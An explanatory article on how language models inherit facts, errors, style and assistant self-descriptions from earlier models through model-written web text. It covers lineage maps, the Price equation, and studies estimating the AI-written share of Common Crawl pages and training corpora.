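# Diffuse ancestry: language models trained on web text written by other models

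## What ancestry means for a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it by feeding text through the network in batches and adjusting its numerical parameters, or weights, after each batch to improve the predictions. Most of this text comes from the public web. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, language models have written a growing part of the public web, so a new model picks up some of its habits from older ones, whether its developers want that or not.

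Some of a language model's ancestry is easy to trace. For example, a developer may download an existing model, train it a little further and publish the result under a name that includes the original's. Ancestry through web text is usually harder to trace, because the text comes from many models and companies, is mixed with human writing, and rarely identifies the model that wrote it. *Diffuse ancestry* is descent from many earlier models through text whose sources nobody recorded. These ancestors belong to the *model population*, which consists of all the language models in use at a given time whose text can reach later training corpora.

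### From web crawl to finished model

Few developers document the whole process of making a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code along with the weights. The team started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages saved by a program that follows links. They took 104 snapshots of it, running to the end of 2024 and containing 252.6 billion documents. They stripped out the page code and discarded spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive documents and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated boilerplate reduced that to 9.7 billion. A classifier then graded the remaining pages for quality, and the team dropped the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. The final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens (words or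 fragments of words), 76.1 percent of them from web pages.

Training on a mix like this is called *pretraining*. The model's only task is to predict text of all kinds, and the resulting "base model" can continue a contract or a recipe but does not reliably answer questions. The Olmo 3 team added a shorter "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage on long documents.

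*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 was trained on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training took about nine days for the version with 32 billion parameters, compared with about 47 days for everything before it.

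Text from earlier models can enter at any of these stages. Developers mostly add it deliberately in midtraining and post-training, while in pretraining it can come in with text crawled from the web.

### How one model descends from another

The most direct form of descent is *fine-tuning*, in which a developer copies a parent model's weights and continues training on new data. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives the usual formal picture, in which every fine-tuned model has exactly one parent and the whole family forms a tree with a pretrained model at its root. Such trees can be large. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 derivatives of a single IBM model, Granite 3.1, over five generations.

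A merged model has several parents, because the developer creates it by averaging the weights of existing models. Developers can freely combine merging with fine-tuning. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of one base model, Qwen 2.5-7B, that were made by fine-tuning, merging, or both in succession.

In deliberate distillation, the developer chooses a teacher model, has it generate text, and trains the new model on that text without copying the teacher's weights. For example, Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen3 to rewrite mathematical web pages, GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write step-by-step reasoning.

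Descent through the web resembles distillation, except that nobody chooses the teacher. Someone posts a product description written by a chatbot, a crawler saves the page, the page passes the filters, and a new model trains on it. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, reviewed developers' own papers and found that training sets overlap heavily, with Common Crawl in many of them. They concluded that future models will train on each other's output as well as their own. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Developers also use recent crawls. The web data for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) run up to October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared.

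### Who keeps a record

Initialisation, merging and distillation all require a developer to pick a particular model and either obtain its weights or run it to get text, so at some point somebody knows its name. A *traceable parent* is an ancestor whose contribution is documented in this way.

Much of that documentation is public. On Hugging Face, the largest repository of open models, a tag in a model's metadata can identify the model it came from. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses about 3.02 million of these parent–child links from July 2025. The links cover fine-tuning, merging, adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). They don't cover distillation, which developers tend to record in technical reports instead. Licences give developers a practical reason to record it.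 Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use an existing mathematics dataset, but Llama models had generated it and its licence had extra restrictions, so they made their own version with Qwen3.

The record still has large gaps. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60 percent of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their heritage, and Laufer and colleagues found that only 67 percent had a model card, the main form of documentation there. Commercial developers don't disclose more either, and Vu and colleagues report that papers on models published after 2023 do not specifically describe the training data. But these gaps exist because people did not fill in a form or companies did not publish what they know. When the weights are public, researchers can compare them to infer much of the missing family tree.

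With web text, information about which model wrote it is usually lost before a developer collects the page. People who post a chatbot's answer rarely say which chatbot it came from, and they may have edited the answer first. The crawler saves the page's address, a date and the page's contents. None of these normally names a model, so a developer who trains on the page has no private record to disclose. Detection software of the sort that Visokay and colleagues used estimates whether a model helped write a text, not which model it was.

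This makes it slightly misleading to call any model the "root" of a family tree. A pretrained model counts as a root because it wasn't fine-tuned from another model, but if its corpus came from a recent crawl, it very probably has ancestors too. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* puts base models under "Other", together with models whose lineage information is incomplete or unavailable, which seems appropriate for a base model trained on a 2025 crawl.

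### The lineage map

A *lineage map* is a record of which earlier models each model derives from, and with what weight. It can take the form of a table with a row for each child and a column for each possible parent. The entry a_ij, the *ancestry weight*, is the part of child i's model-derived inheritance that comes from earlier model j. Each row sums to 1. With invented numbers:

| | Parent A | Parent B | Parent C | Sum |
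|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Child 1** | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| **Child 2** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |

In a map of direct parents, a plain fine-tune has a single 1 in its row and zeros elsewhere, and an equal merge of two models has two entries of 0.5. The rows leave out human-written text, so two child models can have identical rows even if one trained almost entirely on human writing and the other hardly at all.

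For distillation, one can at least try to calculate how much each source model contributed. In four of the synthetic datasets in Olmo 3's midtraining mix, Qwen3 produced about 7.35 billion tokens, GPT-4o mini 5.9 billion and Qwen2.5 3 billion. Measured by tokens, their weights within this group are 0.45, 0.36 and 0.18. Token counts are a crude measure, though, because Qwen3 was rewriting existing pages, so some of the content came from those pages, and because a token near the end of training may not have the same effect as one near the beginning.

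The larger problem is that this row omits any model-written text in Common Crawl. The four datasets total about 16 billion tokens, while the pretraining mix contains 4.51 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. If models had written one percent of that web text (a figure chosen only for illustration, since many of the pages predate chatbots), that would be about 45 billion tokens, nearly three times the traceable amount, and nobody could say which columns of the table they belong in.

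### The Price equation and its need for links

Evolutionary biologists have a standard way to connect a population's average with its lines of descent, which George Price published in 1970. Let z_i be the value of some *trait* in parent i. For a language model a trait is any measurable property, such as the percentage of answers in which it uses a certain phrase. Let w_i, the parent's fitness, be its number of children. In the basic form, where each child has one parent, the Price equation is

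w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here w̄ is the average number of children per parent, and Δz̄ is the children's average trait minus the parents' average. For each parent, Δz_i is the average trait among its own children minus its own trait. The selection part, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness (number of children) and trait, which is positive when parents with high trait values tend to have more children. The transmission part, E(w Δz), is the average over parents of w_i times Δz_i, and it includes every difference between children and their own parents. The equation splits the change in the average trait into a part due to some parents having more children than others and a part due to children differing from their parents.

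For example, two parent models, A and B, might use a phrase in 10 and 30 percent of their answers. Developers fine-tune four children from them, which use the phrase in 10, 12, 14 and 26 percent of their answers. The average falls by 4.5 points, from 20 to 15.5. If A is the parent of the first three children and B of the last, selection accounts for −5 points and transmission for +0.5 (both after division by w̄, the mean number of children per parent, which is 2). In that case, the phrase became rarer because developers preferred to build on A.

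Now suppose the record was wrong, and A had only the first child while B had the other three. The six measured rates and the total of −4.5 stay the same, but selection now contributes +5 points and transmission −9.5. In this history, developers preferred the parent that used the phrase more, and fine-tuning suppressed the phrase. Someone with the six rates but no record of parentage could not tell which of the two histories was correct.

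The Price equation's terms are defined using the links between ancestors and descendants. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that a type's frequency among the descendants means the fraction of them that derive from ancestors of that type, whatever the descendants themselves are like. Without the links, neither this fraction nor w_i is defined. Frank also points out that the equation holds even if descendants are assigned to ancestors arbitrarily. It is an identity, true of any two populations and any mapping between them, so checking that it holds cannot reveal a false lineage map.

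Diffuse ancestry is another problem for the basic Price equation, because a model trained on a web crawl has no single parent. Borgstede (2023), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, describes a similar difficulty with human culture, where people influence one another and "parentage" is hard to define. Some versions of the equation allow for many parents, but they require the strength of each link, which nobody knows for web text.

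### Doing without the links

A *mean-field treatment* models each member of a population as responding to the population's average or overall distribution, instead of to particular other members. Physicists developed the approach for systems with too many interacting particles to follow one by one.

A crowded restaurant works in much the same way. Guests raise their voices to be heard above the noise of everyone else's. The noise level in the room is usually enough to predict how loudly a guest will speak, even if we don't know which tables she can overhear. The prediction is wrong for a guest sitting next to a loud birthday party.

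For language models, the counterpart of the room is the *shared pool*, the model-written text available to everyone who trains the next generation. The counterpart of the noise level is the *pool mean*, the average trait value in that text, with each model weighted by the fraction of the pool it wrote. If every developer drew at random from the same pool, every row of the lineage map would be the same apart from sampling error. Vu and colleagues use a similar theoretical model, in which several developers contribute equal shares of synthetic text and training treats all text from one generation the same, whichever developer's model wrote it.

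In practice, developers choose their training text rather than drawing it at random from the pool. The Olmo 3 filters kept only English pages, while those for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* kept English and Chinese pages from a crawl that ran ten months later. An earlier model that writes mostly in Chinese could therefore have a large weight in the JoyAI-LLM Flash row and almost none in the Olmo 3 row. Deliberate distillation makes the rows differ more, because each team chooses its own teachers. An average over the pool hides these differences. That may do no harm for some traits, but whether a population average can stand in for the missing links remains an open question.

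## How much model-written text reaches training corpora

How strongly the shared pool can affect a new model depends partly on the *synthetic share*, written α, which is the fraction of the model's training text that comes from the pool. Developers can't look up α, because web pages are rarely labeled as model-written. Researchers have instead counted model-written pages in web crawls, which are the raw material for training corpora. Estimating α from those counts requires working out how a developer's filtering and weighting change the proportion of model-written text.

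### Counting pages in a crawl

Visokay and colleagues reached their estimate of about 24 percent by examining 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from January 2019. For each snapshot, they sorted domains (whole sites, such as harvard.edu) into six tiers by how many well-linked sites link to them. They drew 20,000 domains across the tiers, then picked pages at random within each domain. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, excluding menus and other boilerplate, and 58 percent of captures met that condition. They then reweighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its share of all eligible pages.

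To decide which pages a model had written or edited, they used detection software, which makes errors in both directions. It flags some human text (false positives) and misses some model-written text. Its *sensitivity* is the fraction of model-written pages that it does flag. If p is the true share of model-written pages, S the sensitivity and F the false-positive rate, the detector flags a fraction f of all pages, where

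f = pS + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives the corrected share:

p = (f − F) / (S − F)

The study's main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, when models had written almost nothing on the web. It caught 72 percent of the fully model-written English texts in one benchmark. At these rates, if the detector flags 5 percent of pages, the true share is only 0.7 percent, and if it flags 20 percent, the true share is 23 percent. Uncorrected counts therefore overstate the amount of model-written text when it is rare and understate it when it is common.

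Some detectors are too inaccurate for any correction to help. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) tested three on academic writing with a known proportion of AI-generated sentences. Whatever the true proportion was, RADAR labelled almost everything as AI-generated, and Fast-DetectGPT labelled only a small portion. In the formula, S and F are nearly equal for these two detectors, so the denominator is close to zero.

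Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the correction. Their statistical model estimates the error rates and the share of model-written pages together, and it lets the false-positive rate vary with a page's language, length, domain type and link tier. That rate can vary widely. Open Pangram flagged 28.5 percent of the pre-2022 captures that combined English with another language. To check that flags on pre-2022 pages were mistakes, the team ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of those pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of them, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those.

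The estimated share for August 2026 is 23.6 percent, with a 95 percent credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

This interval understates the uncertainty because it leaves out doubt about the structure of the statistical model. For crawls after 2021, the team had no set of pages that they could assume were human-written, so a rise in flags could mean more model-written text or a detector that makes more mistakes on newer pages. They assumed that the error rates changed once, after the end of 2021, and then stayed constant. Versions of the model that kept this assumption but let the share change over time gave between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. A version with no change in the error rates gave 27.7 percent but fitted the data much worse. In a smaller pilot, the team let the false-positive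 rate drift from one crawl to the next and got anything from 9 to 22 percent, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not tell from the data whether this version or the main one was more accurate.

In the most recent crawls, the second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, and according to the fitted model it is close to uninformative on web pages. The estimate of 24 percent therefore depends largely on one detector, Open Pangram.

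### Where the model-written pages are

Model-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6 percent of pages in the most central tier contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5 percent in the least central tier. The most central tier contains 0.001 percent of domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, while the least central tier consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two least central tiers hold 70.5 percent of eligible pages and account for 78.8 percent of the increase since December 2021.

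Language makes about as much difference as links do. The estimate is 32.8 percent for English-only pages and 17.0 percent for pages with no English. The second estimate is less reliable, because Open Pangram detected only 36 percent of the model-written texts in the non-English benchmark, and reasonable alternative versions of the statistical model gave estimates from 13.3 to 18.4 percent. The estimate for English-only pages was much higher in every version.

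Commercial sites have far more model-written text than public institutions. The team estimates the share at 29.5 percent for .com pages, 20.4 percent for .net, 14.6 percent for .org, 6.1 percent for .edu and 5.8 percent for .gov. Other differences between the pages, such as .gov pages having more links pointing to them, could explain only part of the gap between .com and .gov. It fell from 23.6 to 18.9 points when the team gave every domain type the same mix of languages, lengths and link tiers.

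Two developers can therefore start from the same crawl and get quite different synthetic shares. A developer who kept only the English pages of the August 2026 crawl, as the Olmo 3 team did with older crawls, would have a synthetic share of about 33 percent before applying any other filter.

### Why other studies give different numbers

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive's oldest copy of each page. Its detector classed about 35 percent of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The highest figure comes from the marketing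 agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) reports that 49.9 percent of new English articles were primarily AI-generated in the first quarter of 2026.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All eligible pages in a crawl | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages in a crawl | August 2026 | 33% |
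| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in a crawl | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in a crawl, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | Early 2026 | 50% |

Much of the spread comes from whether an estimate covers all the pages in a crawl or only the new ones. This is clearest in the Pew figures, which come from the same crawl and the same detector. Excluding pages that are older than ChatGPT or have no date raises the share from 10 to 35 percent. The 35 percent is only a rough guide to new pages in general, since Pew Research Center could find a publication date for just 10 to 15 percent of pages, and these are not a random subset. Still, the two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the pages in the crawl were new,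 which seems plausible.

Graphite's figure is higher still, even though its definition is stricter in one respect. It counts an article only if detectors attribute most of it to AI, while Pew counted any page that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). Graphite's figure is probably higher because it sampled a narrower set of pages. It included only pages whose code marks them as articles and which its own classifier identified as articles or listicles, so it left out most of what small businesses put on their sites.

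The treatment of AI-edited text seems to matter less for Graphite's count, because its detectors found few mixed articles. GPTZero labelled 6.4 percent of the articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9 percent. However, Graphite did not test the detectors on articles that a person had rewritten from an AI draft, so mixed articles could be more common than this. Dolezal and colleagues would also have missed mixed pages, since they judged each page by its longest paragraph alone. A page with a human-written introduction and a long AI-generated summary would count as AI-generated.

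Graphite also found that the model-written share of new articles has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages has been rising faster than before. These findings are compatible because, if half of new articles are model-written, the share of all pages keeps rising as new pages accumulate, even if people don't change how they write articles. Accumulation alone would not make the rise speed up, but the share among other kinds of page may be rising toward the share among articles. Most of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured was on the sites of small businesses and local groups.

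The hardest difference to explain is between Pew's 10 percent for English pages and the 32.8 percent that Visokay and colleagues give for English-only pages one month later. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same Open Pangram model. Pew did not correct for detector error, but correction doesn't account for much of the gap. At Pew's threshold the detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 72 percent, the formula turns 10 percent into about 13 percent. (The sensitivity at Pew's threshold may have been lower, but it would have to be about 28 percent to reach 32.8.)

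Another part of the difference comes from which text each team gave the detector. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with too little of it, whereas Pew used the whole body text. Visokay and colleagues say that without the extraction step, the detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of English captures. Pew's result of 10 percent is below that range, so some of the difference remains unexplained, although Visokay and colleagues say the range "brackets" Pew's result.

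The two teams agree much more closely on where model-written text appears. Pew also found about twice as much on .com as on .org, and very little on .edu and .gov. For an unfiltered crawl in mid-2026, 24 percent is a reasonable working figure, but the true share could be much lower.

### From crawl to corpus

None of these studies measured a filtered training corpus. An easy way to look for model-written text in a corpus is to count words that chatbots use unusually often, but it is hard to convert the counts into a share of the corpus. Bestvater and colleagues tracked a list of these words, including "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2024, and was still 26 two years later. Over those two years, the proportion of .com pages flagged by the detector more than doubled, and em dashes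 became about twice as common. A word list from 2023 can therefore miss much of the later growth, probably because newer models write differently.

Without a direct measurement, the best one can do is work out whether each step of corpus building raises or lowers the share of model-written text.

*Deduplication*, the removal of copies, tends to raise the share of recent pages in a corpus, and with it the synthetic share. An old page may appear unchanged in dozens of web snapshots, of which deduplication keeps only one copy, while a page from last month has had less time to accumulate copies. Deduplication probably does little to remove model-written pages that cover the same topic in slightly different words. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated and AI-assisted sites were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, but the similarity scores were 0.07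 and 0.05 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Software that looks for near copies would not treat texts this different as duplicates.

*Quality filters* have a less predictable effect. Suppose that a share p of the crawled pages is model-written, and that the filter keeps human-written pages K times as often as model-written ones. The share after filtering is

p / (p + K(1 − p))

If p is 24 percent and K is 2, the model-written share falls to 0.24 / (0.24 + 1.52), or about 13.6 percent. But K could be less than 1. Chatbots write fluent, grammatical, well-organised text, and a classifier that selects for these qualities could favour it. If the filter kept model-written pages twice as often as human-written ones, the share would rise to about 38.7 percent.

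Search results provide some evidence that selection can greatly reduce the share of model-written text. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, Graphite found in 2025 that 14 percent of the articles ranking in Google Search were AI-generated, when about half of new articles were. But Google's results include older articles, which lowers the figure for reasons unrelated to quality. Search engines can also use links and reputation, while a classifier for training data often has only the text of the page.

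Simple filtering rules can also change the share. The Olmo 3 team, for example, dropped very short documents. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2 percent of pages with at least 300 words contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 15.2 percent of pages with fewer than 150. Dropping every page with fewer than 150 words would raise the overall share from about 24 to 26 percent, a small effect compared with that of keeping only English pages.

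*Source weights* determine how much each kind of text counts in the final mix. If source s has weight w_s and a fraction p_s of its text is model-written, the model-written share of the mix is the sum of w_s × p_s over all sources. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, 76.1 percent of tokens came from web pages. If 13.6 percent of those tokens were model-written and the other sources contained no model-written text, the share for the whole mix would be about 10 percent.

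Developers can further lower the share of model-written text by giving more weight to carefully edited sources. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) estimated that 4.36 percent of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024 contained significant AI-generated content. Most of Wikipedia is older than that, so the share for the whole encyclopedia was presumably lower. Licensing archives could also help. Axios notes that some paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably human-written, block Common Crawl. Developers who license these articles add human text that the crawl lacks.

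Repeating a page during training gives it more weight. The Olmo 3 team used the pages it ranked highest for quality up to seven times, so one of them could count seven times as much as a page that barely passed. Repetition therefore raises the share of model-written text if those pages cluster near the top of the ranking, and lowers it if they cluster near the bottom.

### Old crawls and new ones

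The age of the crawls may matter more than any of these steps. Developers often pool many years of crawls, but the 35 percent share that Dolezal and colleagues report describes new sites. They argue that this share makes model collapse (a loss of quality or diversity from repeated training on model output) an empirical concern, and that future models will inevitably train on largely AI-generated data.

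Olmo 3's 104 snapshots run to the end of 2024, and only about 16 date from after ChatGPT's release. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that the model-written share of English-only pages rose from about 3 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent at the start of 2025. If that share averaged roughly 10 percent in the 16 recent snapshots, and every snapshot contributed equally, the share across all 104 would be only about 1.5 percent.

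Deduplication could have raised the share of model-written text. It reduced the Olmo 3 collection from 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion. If every document it removed had been human-written, the share would have quadrupled to about 6 percent. So a reasonable guess for Olmo 3, before quality filtering, is between 1.5 and 6 percent.

Perhaps a third of the English pages in a corpus built mainly from 2026 crawls would contain model-written text before filtering. Developers have some reason to use recent crawls, because they want their models to know about recent events. But they can keep using an old corpus indefinitely, so the synthetic share of their training data doesn't have to rise as the web's does.

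### Text that developers generate on purpose

Developers also add large amounts of model-written text themselves. For example, four synthetic datasets supply about 16 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining stage. These tokens do not count towards α, because they come from traceable parents. Post-training relies even more on model-written text, but Dolezal and colleagues expect AI-generated web pages to have little effect on it, because developers mostly generate post-training data afresh or take it from training environments.

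A detector run on a finished corpus would flag both a blog post written by a chatbot and a textbook chapter that the developer generated with its own model. Unless the corpus labels each document's source, the measured share of model-written text will combine text from models the developer can identify with text from models it can't.

A single document can have both a known and an unknown model ancestor. The Olmo 3 team had Qwen3 rewrite mathematical web pages. If an unidentified model had written one of those pages, the new version would descend from both that model and Qwen3. Rewriting may remove the first model's style but keep its solution, including any mistakes. Such documents are probably rare when the original pages come from old crawls.

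Olmo 3's training data probably includes less model-written text that was added deliberately than model-written text that came in through Common Crawl. Even if models wrote only one percent of the Common Crawl text, that would be nearly three times as much as the four datasets contain. A rough estimate is that models wrote 1.5 to 6 percent of the Common Crawl pages, though their share of the tokens may differ.

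### Pages, tokens and influence

Language models train on tokens, and longer pages have more of them. The K formula works for length too. If 24 percent of pages were model-written but human-written pages were on average twice as long, models would have written 13.6 percent of the tokens. If model-written pages were on average twice as long instead, models would have written 38.7 percent.

It is unclear which of these is closer to the truth. Visokay and colleagues found a higher share of model-written pages among those with 300 words or more, which suggests that the token share could be higher than the page share. But they grouped all such pages together, so a 20,000-word human-written report would count the same as a 400-word chatbot article. They also assumed that the detectors are equally sensitive at all lengths. If the detectors miss more of the short model-written texts, the true difference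 between short and long pages is smaller than it appears.

A page counts as AI-edited even if a person wrote nearly all of it and a chatbot only polished the wording. Treating every token on such pages as model-written would overstate how much text came from models.

Even an exact token share would not measure how much those tokens influence the new model. A thousand model-written pages that repeat what human-written pages already say may teach it very little. But a small share can have a large effect on habits that are rare in human writing. Suppose people use a certain phrase once per million words and models use it 100 times per million. If models wrote 5 percent of the words in a corpus, they would account for 84 percent of the phrase's occurrences.

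## What a model takes over from text written by other models

Ancestry matters only for traits that differ between models and pass from one to another through the text they write. Correct spelling isn't such a trait, because a new model will learn it whether chatbots or people wrote its training text.

*Transmission fidelity* is a measure of how fully a trait passes. Suppose we knew the value of a trait in many new models, and also its average in the part of the shared pool that went into each one's training. If we plotted the children's values against the pool's, transmission fidelity would be the slope b of the line through the points:

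z_child = c + b × z_pool

A slope of 0 means the child's trait doesn't depend on the pool. A slope of 1 means that if a phrase is 10 points more common in the pool, it is also 10 points more common in the child.

The simplest case is a base model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text. Suppose again that people use a phrase once per million words, that models use it 100 times, and that the synthetic share α is 5 percent. The child then uses the phrase 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 times per million. If the pool's rate rises to 200, the child's rises to 10.95. The child's rate rises by 5 when the pool's rises by 100, so the slope is 0.05, the same as α.

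For many traits, though, most of the corpus is irrelevant. Nearly every document is evidence about grammar, so the pool's share of that evidence is close to α. But very few documents show how a chatbot answers a question about itself, and chatbots wrote many of them. If 90 percent of those documents came from the pool, the slope for that trait could be about 0.9 even with an α of 5 percent. Post-training can then weaken or hide what the base model learned.

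### Facts and errors

Facts may already have passed from one company's models to another's without anyone intending it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly.

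A language model is more likely to learn a fact if many documents state it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that accuracy on trivia questions depended strongly on the number of relevant documents in the pretraining corpus. Varied formats also help. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) compared versions of OLMo-2 7B trained on the same number of tokens of generated textbooks, question-and-answer posts, blogs, or a mixture of the three. The mixture did best on most measures, although textbooks alone did slightly better on multiple-choice questions that required an inference. Chatbots add this kind of varied repetition to the web because people ask them to turn the same material into summaries, blog posts and forum answers.

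True facts are weak evidence of ancestry. A chatbot that gives the right boiling point for water learned it from human text, and its descendants probably trained on much of the same text. Errors are better evidence because some are rare in human writing. Training to predict the next token gives a model no separate signal for truth, so it can learn an error that appears on many pages as easily as a fact, unless other pages contradict it.

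A common error of this kind is naming the wrong company as the model's maker. Bill Yuchen Lin, who released a demo for chatting with base models, noticed that the base version of Meta's Llama-3-8B often says that OpenAI built it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) studied models that are confused about their identity and found that 63 percent of the confusion was about their creator. For a base model, the most likely explanation is that chatbots in the training text mostly named OpenAI as their maker, so "OpenAI" is a good prediction of what a chatbot will answer. But people have also written a lot about ChatGPT, so the mistake doesn't prove that the model trained on ChatGPT's output.

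### Style

Every page a model writes is an example of its style, whatever the subject. A model trained on those pages therefore has more opportunities to learn the style than to learn any single fact.

There is good evidence that base models pick up the style of their training text. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent the past, partly by checking which of several answers each model rated as most probable. Models trained mainly on recent text sometimes scored worse than chance when the answers were long, probably because they gave modern phrasing a higher probability than period phrasing. talkie-1930, a model trained on text from before 1931, did best in every category. Fine-tuning on period text also greatly improved the scores of a modern model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

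Chatbot style presumably passes on in the same way, but the direct evidence is weaker. Anand (2023), in *Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT generated text on downstream tasks*, pretrained one copy of a small model, RoBERTa, on news articles by journalists and another on ChatGPT's versions of them. The two copies did not differ significantly at classifying film reviews, finding names in text or answering questions, and they showed similar gender bias. This suggests that model-written news is an adequate substitute for human news on those tasks. The study can't show whether RoBERTa picked up ChatGPT's style, because RoBERTa learns to fill in missing words and Anand never had it write articles.

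A model can also influence another's style without writing any of its training text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tried to turn talkie into a conversation partner with as little modern influence as possible. They took their first training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score talkie's answers and trained talkie to produce answers that scored well. After this process, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote listicles. An estimate of transmission fidelity based on finished assistants would count such habits as inherited from the web, even when they came from a judge the developers chose.

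### Self-description as an assistant

Sentences like "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings" seem to be the clearest candidates for what a model picks up from other models' text on the web, since people don't describe themselves that way. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted such phrases in four datasets. The Pile is a pretraining corpus from before chatbot transcripts were widely available, and Dolma v1.7 is a later one that includes some. The other two are post-training mixtures for OLMo 2, one made of example conversations and the other of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

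| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Example conversations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

"As an AI language model" is about 9,500 times as frequent in the example conversations as in Dolma.

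Šekrst had expected a base model trained on Dolma-era text to pick up the formula during pretraining. To check, Šekrst gave the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" at many points in its training and recorded the probability of several next words. After 4 trillion tokens, "access" had a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" 0.0013, as in ordinary English, where "I don't have access" is far more common than "I don't have feelings". Fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations then raised the probability of "feelings" to 0.25.

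The base model had still learned in pretraining to write lines for a chatbot character. About 29 percent of its continuations referred to an AI in the third person, with phrases like "the chatbot replied". It also wrote as an AI in the first person 765 times, but 74 percent of these came from prompts that began a story about a chatbot. Post-training made the chatbot character the default speaker.

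The character need not have come from chatbots. Phrases that report a chatbot's speech occur 1,415 times in Dolma and 138 times in the Pile, but Dolma is almost seven times as large, so their rate there is only about 1.5 times as high. Human fiction and journalism about talking machines could account for much of it.

These results are for a small model, and Dolma only approximates OLMo 2's pretraining text. A 2026 crawl contains much more chatbot writing, but the formula may be scarce there too, because someone who publishes a chatbot's product description has good reason to delete a sentence about being a language model. The shared pool contains a selected sample of what chatbots write, so a trait common in their conversations can be almost absent from it.

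Other parts of the assistant persona may also come from human writing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the persona in models' activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They had chat models play up to 275 roles, such as an editor or a jester, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary assistant voice, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Pushing a chat model's activations along this direction made the model less likely to abandon the assistant persona.

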